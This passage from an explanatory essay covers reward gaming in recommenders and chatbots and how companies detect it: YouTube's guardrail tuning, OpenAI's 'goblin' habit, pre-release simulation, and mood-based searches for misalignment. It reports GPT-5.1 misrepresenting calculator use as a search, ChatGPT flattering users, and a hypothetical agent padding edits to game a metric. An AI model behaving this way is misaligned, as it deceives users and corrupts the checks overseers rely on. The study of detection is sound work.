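*Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) later tried fixed quotas on Kwai, a related app, in Brazil. Separate parts of the model propose videos for watch time, sharing and newness, and each supplies a fixed share of the candidates. Over seven days, the measure for new videos rose by 2.09% and usage time by 0.37%. This suggests that a system can protect new videos without reducing watch time. It does not show that quotas would undo a 45% fall, because the comparison was with a different system in a different market.

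Another way to improve the reward is to use a later signal. *HGenPush* (2026), which chooses videos for phone notifications, found that training on clicks alone led to clickbait. It added a reward based on what people did after the click, so that opening a misleading notification yields less reward.

The best evidence that a limit can hold in a live product comes from YouTube. *ACT* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that adjusts the ranking formula to keep secondary measures above set levels. For a small share of recommendation requests, YouTube shows random pairs of videos in prominent positions. To evaluate a formula, the system averages the secondary measure over the video in each pair that the formula would have ranked higher. It looks for the smallest adjustment that meets every guardrail, and repeats the search regularly, for example daily.

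To test the automatic adjustment, Chang and colleagues changed the ranking model in a way known to lower one secondary measure. The measure fell by 13.40% with a fixed weight and by 2.25% with the automatic adjustment. The smaller fall was still almost three times the 0.8% change that ordinary retraining causes. The offline estimate had a correlation of 0.82 with live results over 100 past tests, so it probably contained some error. The test simulated an accidental side effect and gives no evidence of how the adjustment would handle a ranking model that has learned to raise the secondary measure in some useless way.

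### How to notice gaming

Counting a specific habit takes far less data than measuring users' reactions to it. By the rule of thumb for test sizes, detecting the rise in "bye" from 0.72% to 2.8% takes about 640 replies from each version, while detecting a 28% rise in hearts takes more than 200,000. So a company could compare the rates of many habits before any user sees a new model.

Developers first have to decide what to count, and reading samples helps. Someone who reads 100 replies from Meta's aggressive version has a 94% chance of seeing at least one "bye", compared with 51% for the baseline. One example is therefore weak evidence that "bye" is more common in the aggressive version, but it suggests something to measure.

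OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a search of this kind, although the faulty reward came from OpenAI's personality training, not from users. People had complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, so OpenAI was checking the model for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked the team to include the word "goblin" in the check. Its use had risen by 175% since the model's launch.

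OpenAI found the cause by breaking the rate down by type of conversation. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so mentions were nearly 80 times as frequent there as elsewhere. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward for that personality gave higher scores to replies with "goblin" or "gremlin". The habit had also spread to conversations without the personality. OpenAI had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, so the next model had the habit too.

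Companies can make such comparisons before launch by replaying old conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes removing the old model's last reply from real conversations, having a new model write another, and measuring how often 20 kinds of bad behaviour occurred. The typical predicted rate was wrong by a factor of 1.5. "Bye" became almost four times as common in Meta's aggressive version, so a typical error would not have hidden that increase.

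An automated search of the replayed conversations would also have found a behaviour nobody had listed, in which GPT-5.1 used a web browsing tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. However, some of the method's predictions were wrong by a factor of about ten, it cannot measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and people may use a new model differently from the old one.

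Users' moods can help developers find bad model behaviour. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had AI models read ChatGPT conversations in which the user became more upset and judge whether the chatbot was to blame. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for model behaviour in these conversations as in others. In one, it ended eight replies in a row by offering to do the next step when it could have done it. OpenAI does not train on this measure of mood, which helps keep it useful as a check. But the measure would probably have missed much of the April 2025 problem, because flattered users seldom become upset.

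A metric that reveals a bad habit can become less useful as a check once the reward is changed to fix that habit. After Cursor changed Composer's reward to stop the fall in edits, a steady edit rate was weaker evidence that the agent was behaving well, because training now favored keeping the rate steady. Composer could, for instance, make trivial edits before asking its question. To detect this, Cursor would need another measure that it had kept out of the reward, such as the share of requests users finish without having to ask twice.
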